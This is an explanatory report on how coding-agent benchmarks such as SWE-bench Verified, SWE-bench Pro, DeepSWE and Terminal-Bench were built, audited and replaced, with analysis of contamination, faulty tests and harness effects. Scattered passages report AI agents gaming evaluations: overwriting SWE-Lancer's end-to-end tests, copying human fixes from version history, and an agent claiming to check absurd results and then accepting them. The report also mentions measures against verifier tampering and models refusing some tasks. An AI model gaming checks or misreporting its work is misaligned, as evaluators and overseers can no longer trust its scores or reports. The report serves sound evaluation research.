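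A fairer comparison uses only the August release, the offline tasks and one type of score. On those terms, OpenAI lists partial scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *RSIAgent*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2026) list full-completion scores of 34.72% for Claude Opus 5 and 28.10% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and they found no published figure for GPT-6 Astra. The same column of their table includes Claude Opus 4.8's 20.6%, which came from all 108 tasks rather than the 82 they count in the offline set.

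## What did the multilingual and professional variants test that SWE-bench did not?

SWE-bench Verified had fairer tasks than the original suite, but they still came from a dozen Python projects, mostly needed small fixes, and had public solutions. From October 2024, researchers built variants that changed one or more of these features. Some used other programming languages, and others used paid jobs, larger changes or private code. GDPval tested office work in general rather than just programming.

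### Other languages, and bugs that show up in pictures

For *SWE-bench Multimodal*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) collected 619 tasks from 17 JavaScript projects that display things such as maps, charts and parts of web pages. Every task has an image or video in its bug report or tests. For example, a screenshot may show which words a code-colouring tool has given the wrong colour. The researchers judged the images necessary in 83.5% of the tasks whose bug reports had them. They also estimated that 44% of the tasks would take a developer more than an hour, twice the share in the SWE-bench sample that OpenAI's reviewers rated. The SWE-bench website now lists 480 tasks for this benchmark.

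The best agents solved 12.2% of the tasks, when the record on SWE-bench Lite was 43%. The images account for little of that gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 16% of the 102 development tasks with the images and 13% without them, a difference of about three tasks.

The choice of harness mattered more on JavaScript tasks than on the original SWE-bench. Agentless, which finds the place to edit by analysing the structure of Python code, had solved 16% of the original benchmark with GPT-4o. It solved no JavaScript tasks until Yang and colleagues spent 15 hours writing a new analyser, and then it solved 3.1% with GPT-4o. With SWE-agent, which lets the model search and edit files through commands, GPT-4o solved 12.2%. In one task, Agentless missed the faulty component because the programmer had defined it in a style common in JavaScript but not in Python. GPT-4o found the component when it saw the raw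 code. Most of Agentless's drop was therefore due to the harness, and its scores understated what GPT-4o could do in JavaScript.

SWE-bench Multilingual (Kabir Khandpur and the SWE-bench team, 2025) has 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine languages, including Java, Rust and C. It uses the same format as SWE-bench, so testers can run both the same way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43% of it, compared with 63% of SWE-bench Verified. The 20-point gap is more than five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of tasks. Larger fixes don't explain it either, because the median fix changes only 10 lines.

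Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores ranged from 29% in C and C++ to 58% in Rust. With only 42 to 44 tasks per language, the order of the languages in between is uncertain. Rust had the highest score even though its fixes were longer on average, so patch size is a poor guide to difficulty here, and Khandpur had no human difficulty ratings. *Multi-SWE-bench* includes such ratings, so testers can compare languages on tasks that people rated as equally hard. It began with 1,632 tasks in seven languages and grew to 2,132 in eight with the addition of Python. Sixty-eight expert annotators checked the tasks.

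Scores on SWE-bench Multilingual have little room left to rise. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual*, a page that collects published results, lists a top score of 96.6%, which Anthropic reported for its own Claude Fable 5.2.

### Jobs with a price on them

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer uses more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, with combined payouts of $1 million. Maginative's *OpenAI's New Benchmark Tests AI Models Against Real-World Software Engineering Tasks* describes two types of task. In the coding tasks, the agent fixes a bug or builds a feature, and end-to-end tests check the result. These tests operate the whole application as a user would, so they depend less on how each function is written. In the management tasks, the model chooses among several proposals for doing a job, and its choice is correct if it matches the original hiring manager's.

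A model "earns" the price of each job it completes:

earnings = Σ pᵢxᵢ

Here pᵢ is the price of job i, and xᵢ is 1 if the model completed it and 0 otherwise. This gives expensive jobs more weight than a pass rate does. A model that completed nine $100 jobs and failed one $4,100 job would have a 90% pass rate but earn only 18% of the money.

A price is better evidence of economic value than a reviewer's guess, because a client offered real money. It is weaker evidence of difficulty, since a client may also pay more for an urgent job. The "earnings" also leave out freelance work other than coding, such as finding clients and agreeing on what they want. On management tasks, a model can lose credit for a sound choice if the original manager made a poor one.

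*Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) reports that leading models failed most SWE-Lancer tasks when OpenAI released the benchmark. But Zhu and colleagues found that agents could overwrite its end-to-end tests.

### Larger changes and private code

By September 2025, the best agents were passing more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified, and 161 of its 500 tasks needed changes to only one or two lines. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) was designed as a harder successor at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. It excludes edits of up to 10 lines as trivial, and its human fixes change 107.4 lines across 4.1 files on average. It also limits each project to 100 tasks, so that none can dominate the score as Django does in Verified.

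The suite has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, in three parts:

| Part | Projects | Tasks | Access | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 11 | 731 | Anyone can download the tasks | 23.3% | 22.7% |
| Held-out | 12 | 858 | Private | — | — |
| Commercial | 18 | 276 | Private code, published scores | 14.9% | 17.8% |

The three parts protect against contamination to different degrees. The commercial tasks come from start-ups' private code, which model developers can't download. The other two parts come from open-source projects under copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect the legal risk to keep this code out of commercial training data, but they don't test whether it has. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) lists suites such as SWE-bench-Live that keep adding recent issues, as Jimenez and colleagues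 had proposed.

An agent can also find the correct fix during the run, for example by reading the project's version history. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a paper on a scientific AI model, changed SWE-bench Pro's official environment to prevent this.

OpenAI's reviewers had removed tasks from SWE-bench if their tests demanded unstated details. Deng and colleagues at Scale AI instead kept such tasks and added the missing details to the instructions. Each task has a rewritten description and a list of requirements, and some also name the functions that the tests will call. If a test looks for an exact error message, the requirements give its wording. With such requirements, an agent facing the scikit-learn task described earlier would have known which warning to write. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may become too prescriptive. The agent has to write more code than in SWE-bench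 but has less to work out about what the code should do.

GPT-5 first scored 23.3%, using SWE-agent with up to 200 turns per task. Of its failed runs, 63% ended without a submitted patch, almost always because of trouble with the tools, compared with 26% of Claude Opus 4.1's. GPT-5 classified the failures from the last 20 turns of each run, so the categories are rough. Even so, the two models may differ in coding ability despite their nearly equal scores, because GPT-5 so often failed before submitting any code to test.

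### Work that no test can grade

No simple pass/fail test can judge whether a legal memo or sales presentation is good, so in *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare the work of AI models with that of people. The OpenAI team chose 44 well-paid occupations done mostly on a computer, all from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created GDPval's 1,320 tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's deliverable, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. Every task went through at least three human reviews. A task would take an expert seven hours on average, compared with minutes for many SWE-bench fixes.

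For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked the human and AI deliverables without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and the judges rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the human's. That is close to parity but further from it than it looks, because a tie counts as a success for the model. If a share t of comparisons are ties, a model exactly as good as the human would score

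(1 − t)/2 + t = 0.5 + t/2

With ties in 10% of comparisons, parity would be 55%.

Human judges can accept a good solution that the task's writers didn't anticipate. They also notice qualities that are hard to test automatically, such as layout and appearance, where Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well. GPT-5 did better at following instructions and calculating correctly, so a verifier that checked only the numbers would not have measured Claude's advantage.

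But two experts gave the same verdict only 71% of the time. Suppose that every comparison has one right answer, with no ties, and that each judge independently finds it with probability q. Two judges then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.71 when q is about 0.82. Under these assumptions, even a model that was better on every task would win only about 82% of comparisons, because disagreement pulls win rates towards 50%. This isn't a firm ceiling, since experts would probably agree more often if the model were far better.

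Expert grading is also slow. Each model produced three deliverables per task and three experts graded each one, making 1,980 comparisons per model. At more than an hour per comparison, grading one model separately would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that agreed with the experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with each other, but they still recommend human grading. If the automated grader's mistakes favour a particular style, averaging over more tasks won't remove them.

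Human judges may have preferences of this kind too. The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and other models had recognisable habits. Presentation also affected the results. When the team told GPT-5 to check its formatting and accuracy more carefully, its win rate rose by five points. The deliverables improved, but that doesn't mean GPT-5 knew any more about law or finance.

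Patwardhan and colleagues argue that GDPval has no upper limit, because once AI systems consistently beat the human deliverables, they can replace those deliverables with a stronger model's. The comparisons would remain informative, but a 50% win rate against a model would mean something different from 50% against a person, so win rates from before and after the change would not form a continuous trend.

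*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related question of whether AI can automate remote work. Parity on GDPval wouldn't settle that question, because GDPval's tasks supply the full context in one request and leave out conversations with colleagues and work that needs proprietary software. In a separate experiment, models did worse when the request contained less context.

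### What could explain a lower score?

GPT-5 scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified and 23.3% on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a gap of more than 46 points. Harder tasks could explain the gap, but so could contamination that raised the Verified score, faulty tests that lowered the Pro score, or a poor fit between GPT-5 and SWE-agent.

Faulty tests can't explain the whole drop. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates from an audit that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. If all of those tasks rejected every solution and GPT-5 could solve 70% of the rest, as it did on Verified, it would score 49% (0.7 × 0.7). Broken tasks would then account for about 21 points of the drop, leaving about 26 unexplained. Their real effect was probably smaller, since some have tests that are too lenient. The most direct check is to repair the tests and grade the same patches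 again, because only the tests would change.

The effect of contamination is harder to isolate. Yang and colleagues compared older and newer issues, as Jimenez and colleagues had done. GPT-4o did better on issues resolved after its training data ended, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same on SWE-bench Multilingual issues from 2024 (46%) as on those from 2021 or earlier (42%). So there's little sign that memorised solutions raised the scores on these two variants. Memorised solutions could still have raised the Verified scores used for comparison, which would make the gap between Python and other languages look too large.

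Deng and colleagues attribute the lower scores on SWE-bench Pro's commercial tasks to more complex code, but contamination of the public tasks would produce the same pattern. The held-out tasks resemble the public ones but stay private, so scores on them would help show whether developers had tuned their agents to the public tasks. They couldn't rule out contamination entirely, because the held-out code also comes from open-source projects that models may have been trained on. A stronger test would use new tasks from the same public projects, matched to the old ones for difficulty and written after the model's training ended. If the model did much worse on the new tasks, it had probably memorised some of the old solutions.

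Researchers would have to hold other conditions fixed to show that a variant needs a harder skill. To compare programming languages, they could write the same small application in Python and Rust, put the same bug in both, and run one model in a harness that works equally well with each. A lower score in Rust would be good evidence that the model is weaker at Rust. To test the effect of larger changes, they could time skilled programmers on tasks from SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro, then compare the model's scores on tasks that took people equally long. If most of the gap between the two scores disappeared, the longer tasks in SWE-bench Pro would be its likely cause.

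## Why did OpenAI stop recommending SWE-bench Verified and then SWE-bench Pro?

OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because many of the tasks that models still failed had faulty tests, and because leading models had memorised some of the solutions. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July it withdrew that recommendation after estimating that about 30% of Pro's public tasks were broken.

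### The February audit

The best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) examines whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

OpenAI ran its model o3 on the tasks 64 times and picked out the 138 that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each of these tasks, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and required one particular way of writing the solution. In 26, they were too wide and checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description. The other seven had assorted problems.

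One task with narrow tests comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wanted pylint's diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in the code about the kind of value a variable holds. The human programmer put part of the fix in a new function called get_annotation, and the tests import that function by name. The task description doesn't mention the name, so an agent that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. The task had passed the filters for both SWE-bench and Verified.

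The wide test comes from SymPy, the algebra system. One of its functions looks for whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, then x = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. The agent's task is to fix only this bug. The human programmer had fixed two other issues in the same pull request, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often restored the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

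The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks that OpenAI selected, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports it as a share of the whole benchmark, which would mean 297 faulty tasks. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of all 500, which is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%.

If the reviewers were right, at least 82 tasks are flawed, and there could be more because OpenAI didn't review 362 of the tasks. o3 solved those consistently, so few of them can have tests that reject every correct solution. But some may have tests that accept incorrect patches, and auditing tasks that a model failed is a poor way to find those.

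If the tests for all 82 faulty tasks rejected every solution written from the description alone, an agent without inside knowledge could score at most 83.6%. The best score was already 80.9%, so the tests may have caused more of the slowdown than the models did.

### Had the models memorised the solutions?

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task, from Django, required a new setting called edit_only that the task description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1. OpenAI takes this as a sign of contamination, because the model had information from Django's release notes about the change. The episode shows how knowledge from outside the task can help a model pass an unfair test. It doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 had trained on the benchmark itself, since a programmer who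 knew Django well might also have remembered the setting.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in Verified. GPT-5 was given the task description, the human fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to try different prompts. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed about the task beyond what was in the prompt. When the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its prompts. OpenAI staff reviewed the examples the company published.

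All three models could recall details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced Django's new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. GPT-5.2 reproduced a short Django fix from part of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. The comment was in code that the fix deleted, so an agent working on the task would see it anyway. Claude's answer is therefore good evidence that it had memorised Astropy's code, but weaker evidence that it had memorised the fix.

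These examples show some contamination, but OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model could recall. It also didn't compare the models' scores on memorised tasks with their scores on equally hard tasks they hadn't memorised. Without that comparison, its claim that rising scores "increasingly reflect" exposure to the benchmark is plausible but unproven. The models it questioned also differed in ability, and it left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

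OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the matter. The Decoder points out that a contaminated benchmark can make rival models look better, so a developer may gain from discrediting it. This is a reason to want to see the underlying data, although anyone can check the pylint and SymPy tests.

### How Pro's scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3%

OpenAI recommended Pro because the same questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases of contamination there. No model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. OpenAI acknowledged that Pro wasn't perfect, but it hadn't yet published an audit of Pro's tests.

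The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, described an audit of 100 random Pro tasks, done with Claude. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. One task requires that invited people can join a forum without giving an email address, but its tests always supply one. Another task's tests require a wrong answer, because the program must return "false" when checking whether 3 is "not one of" the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4.

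Scores rose much faster on Pro than they had on Verified. The best score on the 731 public tasks went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but some of that rise came from changes in how testers ran the models. GPT-5 scored the 23.3% in the original paper by Deng and colleagues. In their notes on reproducing the paper, they report a limit of $2 and 50 turns per task, although in the paper itself they give the limit as 200 turns. On their leaderboard, which allows 250 turns and has no cost limit, GPT-5 scores 41.8%. Looser limits could therefore account for about 18 of the 57 points.

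One vendor's list of published scores attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic ran in its own harness. In October 2026, the best score on Scale AI's leaderboard was 61.5%, from Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Fable 5 wasn't listed there, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the harness.

### The July audit

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of Pro's public tasks. An automated filter checked each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways.

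In one review, AI agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which often settles questions the task description leaves open. A researcher then made the final decisions and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the suite. In the other review, five software engineers examined each task and formed their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's figure of about 30% lies between the two results.

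Some tests were too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space where the hidden test requires two. Other task descriptions were misleading or left out requirements that the tests enforced. Scale AI had tried to prevent such faults by adding requirements to the original descriptions, but evidently missed some. OpenAI also found tests that checked too little and so accepted incomplete work.

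OpenAI blames the use of issues and tests that programmers wrote for one another, and now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. It didn't name a replacement for Pro.

### How can a model pass a broken task?

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of them, because passing every sound task would give it only 70%. The table shows the minimum number of broken tasks it must have passed.

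| | Researcher with AI agents | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Tasks passed at 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Broken tasks passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks whose main fault is lenient tests | 30 | 69 |
| Passes that lenient tests can't explain, at least | 26 | 36 |

Lenient tests partly explain the puzzle, because they make a task easier to pass. But even if the model passed every task with lenient tests, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with other faults, or 36 by the engineers' count.

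Some of those passes may be lucky or well-informed guesses. A task is broken if its tests require something the description doesn't mention, but a model may still guess the requirement, for example by following the style of the surrounding code. The reviewers may also have labeled some fair tasks as broken.

Models may also pass some tasks from memory. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), Ganhotra, who writes about coding benchmarks, reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 includes the note "labs have noted evidence of memorization" next to the model's Pro score. Anthropic made a similar disclosure about Claude Opus 4.7 for Verified, Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual.

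Models may also have passed some tasks by copying the answer during the run. According to The Decoder, some models took the human fix from the project's version history. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped Pro from its coding index in June for this reason. Epoch AI prevents this in its runs of Verified by deleting all history after the date of the issue.

Scores on Scale AI's private commercial code give a rough check on memorised and copied answers. According to the vendor's list, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on Pro's public tasks and 23.4% on the commercial ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.9% and 47.1%. If the only difference were that the commercial code is harder, the two models should have lost similar amounts. Memorised or copied fixes may have raised Opus 4.5's public score, but the two models also ran in different harnesses on the public tasks, so we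 can't tell from this comparison.

By the spring of 2026, an Anthropic model had also exceeded the apparent limit on Verified, scoring 93.9% against a limit of 83.6%. It failed only about 30 tasks, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had found faulty. The model may have guessed or remembered the answers, or the faults may have been less serious than the reviewers thought.

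### How the benchmarks' creators replied

In a Hacker News discussion of the February audit, SWE-bench co-creator Ofir Press agreed that Verified was saturated at 93.9%, but said that developers below that score still had room to improve. He added that SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Multimodal weren't saturated, and that every benchmark becomes saturated eventually. His team had already released new kinds of test, such as CodeClash, in which models compete against one another.

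Other readers objected that OpenAI's complaint wasn't about saturation. If a model needs to remember a function's name to pass a task, a higher score may only mean that it remembers more. This is a good objection to comparing models near the top, but it matters less at lower scores. One reader argued that a model scoring 90% is still clearly better than one scoring 40%. Press's point about Multilingual is now much weaker, because Anthropic has since reported a score of 96.6% on it.

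Ganhotra criticizes OpenAI as well as the benchmarks. OpenAI published its overall findings from both audits but not a list of the tasks it judged faulty, so other researchers can't check its verdicts or rescore old results on the sound tasks alone. He proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results and a second score for any cleaner subset. The second score would also show whether the leading models' advantage depends on the faulty tasks.

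Scale AI doesn't appear to have answered the July audit publicly. Its leaderboard page, still online in October 2026, didn't mention the audit. The page's text still listed top scores of around 23%, although the table below it showed the leader at 61.5%. A commenter on the LessWrong post, who had audited all of Pro and judged 15–24% of it unsolvable, reported the problem in Scale AI's code repository and got no reply. A revised suite, SWE-Bench Pro V2, now exists, but its best reported score is already 99.4%.

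### DeepSWE, ProgramBench and ITBench-AA

DeepSWE is the closest replacement for Pro. The start-up Datacurve released it in May 2026, with 113 tasks in five programming languages. Epoch AI explains that Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch for 91 open-source projects and never submitted the solutions to those projects, so no public fix existed for a model to memorise. The handwritten verifiers check what the program does, regardless of how the agent names its functions. In one task, the agent extends a small programming language so that users can take every second or third item from a list. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, solutions need about 5.5 times as many lines of code as Pro's, although the instructions are shorter.

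Datacurve also criticised Pro while promoting its competing benchmark, DeepSWE. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports Datacurve's claim that Pro's verifiers gave the wrong verdict in about a third of the runs it reviewed. This roughly agrees with OpenAI's audit, although Datacurve counted runs, whereas OpenAI counted tasks. ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026) adds that a language model made these judgements, on about 90 runs per model for each benchmark. DeepSWE itself has few tasks about locating bugs and no tasks in C++ or Java.

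When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index, the switch raised GPT-5.5's score in Codex from 65 to 76, even though the model had not changed.

In June 2026, GPT-5.5 led DeepSWE with 70%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 58%. Datacurve revised the grading that month. For the revised version, LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists a top score of 79%, which Meta reported for its own Muse Wonder model in October. With 113 tasks, the 95% interval around that score is about 7.5 points either way, so small leads may be due to chance. DeepSWE's protection against contamination will probably weaken because Datacurve has put the tasks and the agents' attempts online.

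In ProgramBench, from researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard, an agent gets a finished program that it can run but can't read, along with the user documentation, and has to write a whole new program that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small utilities to the video converter FFmpeg and the database SQLite. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the agent has at most a thousand steps and six hours, with no internet access. It tries different inputs, works out the rules behind the outputs and tests its own version against the original. The leading agents spend about a quarter to a third of their actions running the original program.

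An agent solves a ProgramBench task only if its program passes every test, and as of June 2026 no model had solved one. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on six programs (3%). That left plenty of room for improvement, but a single unfair test can make a whole task unsolvable, and an AI agent wrote the tests. Vetto, a company that builds tasks for AI models, has released a 50-task alternative with extra checks for unfair tests and ways to cheat. The original programs are open source, so models may have seen their code in training, although recalling all of SQLite is much harder than recalling a ten-line fix.

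ITBench-AA, from IBM and Artificial Analysis, tests diagnosis rather than coding. The agent receives alerts, error records and measurements from a malfunctioning computer system and has to identify the cause. In one of the 59 incidents, seven alerts for high error rates went off because someone had taken servers offline for maintenance. An agent that misses any root cause gets no credit for that incident. As of June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 46.7% and GPT-5.5 had 45.8%, a difference of about half an incident.

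## How has Terminal-Bench been replaced and revised since 2025?

Terminal-Bench tests agents in a terminal, the text window in which a user types commands to a computer. Stanford University and the Laude Institute, which funds computing research, run the project with about a hundred outside contributors. They released six versions between May 2025 and November 2026. The Terminal-Bench team has repaired and replaced its own benchmark, whereas the suites proposed to replace SWE-bench Verified came from other organisations. The team has often run the same models before and after a change.

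### What does a task contain?

A user can start almost any program from a command line, so one kind of environment can hold very different tasks. The Terminal-Bench team adds that language models work best with text and that a terminal is easy to isolate from the rest of a computer. The first 80 tasks included data analysis, network configuration, games and security problems. The task list in *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Shaw, 2026) also includes medical claims, mechanical parts, mathematical proofs and choral music.

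One of the original tasks uses a Raman spectrum of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The spectrum measures how the graphene scatters laser light. Working in a container that holds the data file, the agent must fit curves to two peaks in the spectrum and write four numbers for each to a file called results.json. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* prints the full instruction. The task's author also supplies a reference solution, a script of commands that proves the task is possible by completing it.

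The tests check the container's final state, so the agent can use any method that produces the right file. According to Terminal-Bench's *Tasks*, the harness copies the tests in only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't read them. In this early format, the agent had three minutes by default, though task authors could change this.

An agent using Terminus, the team's own harness, failed the task. The file gave wavelengths in nanometres, but the agent looked for the peaks at their positions in wavenumbers, the usual unit. The fitting program still returned numbers, some of them absurd, such as negative peak heights. The agent wrote that it was checking the results and then accepted them.

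Terminus gives a model only a terminal and a way to send keystrokes. The team built it as a neutral harness because some other harnesses work only with their own developer's models.

### Six versions in eighteen months

| Version | Date | Tasks | Main change | Best opening score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release | 43.2% (Claude Opus 4) |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks, more thorough checks | — |
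| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks | 83.4% (GPT-5.5) |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New, harder tasks from more fields | 34.4% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Eight tasks removed, 19 fixed, larger limits | 53.9% (Claude Opus 5) |
| 4.1 | By November 2026 | 66 | New verifiers for the same tasks | — |

Most of the dates and task counts come from *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a page by Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the project. The 53.9% is the highest score on its October leaderboard among models available by August. Anthropic reported the 43.2% itself, and a Terminal-Bench (2025) news post four days after the launch called it the best score so far.

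Version 1.0 was far from saturated when the team replaced it. The best score had reached 52% by late June 2025, according to Terminal-Bench's *News*. Merrill and Shaw (2025) write in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* that they wanted to keep pace with better models and were dissatisfied with how well they had checked the tasks. One task involved downloading a video from YouTube, which kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution could work one day and fail the next.

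Time limits had also caused problems. In September 2025, the Terminal-Bench team asked the developer of an agent called OB-1 to resubmit its scores with the correct limits. OB-1 still came first (Terminal-Bench, *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts*, 2025).

The team chose the 89 tasks in version 2.0 to keep the best models below 50%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. Scores soon passed 50%, and by June 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 73.2% in independent tests reported in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*.

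### What did the repairs in 2.1 do to scores?

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re checked Terminal-Bench 2.0 with automated tests and a language model as judge, and found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks (31%). The Terminal-Bench (2026) announcement of version 2.1 describes three kinds of fault. In nine tasks, something on the internet had changed since the release. In eight, at least one valid approach couldn't reliably finish with the time, memory or processing power available. In others, the instructions didn't match the tests. For example, one instruction specified a PostgreSQL query, but the tests required the dialect of a different database system.

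Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists scores before and after the repairs for seven models, each in Terminus 2 and in its developer's own harness. Of the 14 scores, 12 improved. The average gain was 4.8 points overall, 7.1 in the developers' harnesses and 2.5 in Terminus 2. Between versions 2.0 and 2.1, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 58.0% to 70.1% in Claude Code, but only from 62.9% to 63.8% in Terminus 2, which had been its better harness.

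Buchanan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions across 19 agents, so the ranking hardly changed. Comparisons of agents on version 2.0 were therefore mostly sound despite its faults. But an old score can't be converted to the new version by adding a fixed number of points, because the difference was 12.1 points for one pair and −0.9 for another.

Buchanan and colleagues also attributed much of the harness effect to time limits. Moving an OpenAI model from Codex, the company's own harness, to Terminus 2 lowered its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points, but the gap closed when they allowed more time per task.

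Version 2.1 was nearly saturated from the start. By 3 September 2026, the top five entries on Harbor, the platform that runs the benchmark, scored between 85.8% and 87.4%. If these entries are treated as five models, the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues is 0.99 with its default setting and 0.91 when all 89 tasks count, both in the "very high" band.

Under different test conditions, GPT-5.5's published scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 differ by almost ten points, compared with the 1.6 points between those five entries. The model scored 83.4% in Codex on the official leaderboard, and Terminal-Bench also lists it at 78.2% in Terminus 2. R&D World (2026) reports 88.0% from OpenAI and about 81% from Anthropic, which ran the model in mini-SWE-agent.

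### How far did scores fall on 3.0?

Version 3.0 contained 74 tasks in seven fields. Some tasks needed GPUs or several connected containers. Agents had internet access but were told not to look for solutions. The team also moved the verifier, the software that grades the agent's work, to a separate container. When a run ends, the harness copies the agent's files there for grading, so the agent can't tamper with the verifier.

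The Terminal-Bench team published scores for six models on both 2.1 and 3.0. The last column adds the models' later scores on 4.0 from Snorkel AI.

| Model | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |
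| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |

Each model scored 50 to 61.5 points lower on Terminal-Bench 3.0 than on 2.1 because the tasks were harder. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 9.2 points to 19.5, and Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 to 12.7. The team presents the wider lead as evidence that 3.0 separates strong models better. That makes sense, because two models that both solve most of the tasks have few left on which to differ.

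The larger lead on 3.0 is weak evidence from a single pair, because 3.0 also has fewer tasks. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the lead is about 5.8 points on 2.1 and 7.3 on 3.0. The lead therefore grew from 0.8 to 1.7 standard errors, below the 1.96 needed at the 95% level, though a task-by-task comparison might be conclusive. Grok 4.5 fell from second place to fourth, but it had led the next two models by less than a point on 2.1.

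Because the six models ran on both versions, researchers can also use them to link the two scales.

### Why did 4.0 follow a month later?

A task that no agent solves may be hard or impossible, and its score is zero either way. The team had tried to catch impossible tasks before releasing Terminal-Bench 3.0. Its automatic checks required the reference solution to pass and an agent that did nothing to fail. The second requirement guards against the fault that Zhu and colleagues found in τ-bench. Reviewers read records of agents' attempts, and the team also ran agents with instructions to cheat. Justin Bauer, one of the reviewers, then tested whether the hardest tasks could be solved. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), he reports that most could, but a few impossible ones had passed every check. In some of these, the time limit was too short for the work that the reference solution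 assumed.

Version 4.0 dropped eight of the 74 tasks:

- Two were saturated.
- Two led models to refuse the work.
- Two had solutions that were publicly available.
- Two had unresolved faults or didn't run on every platform.

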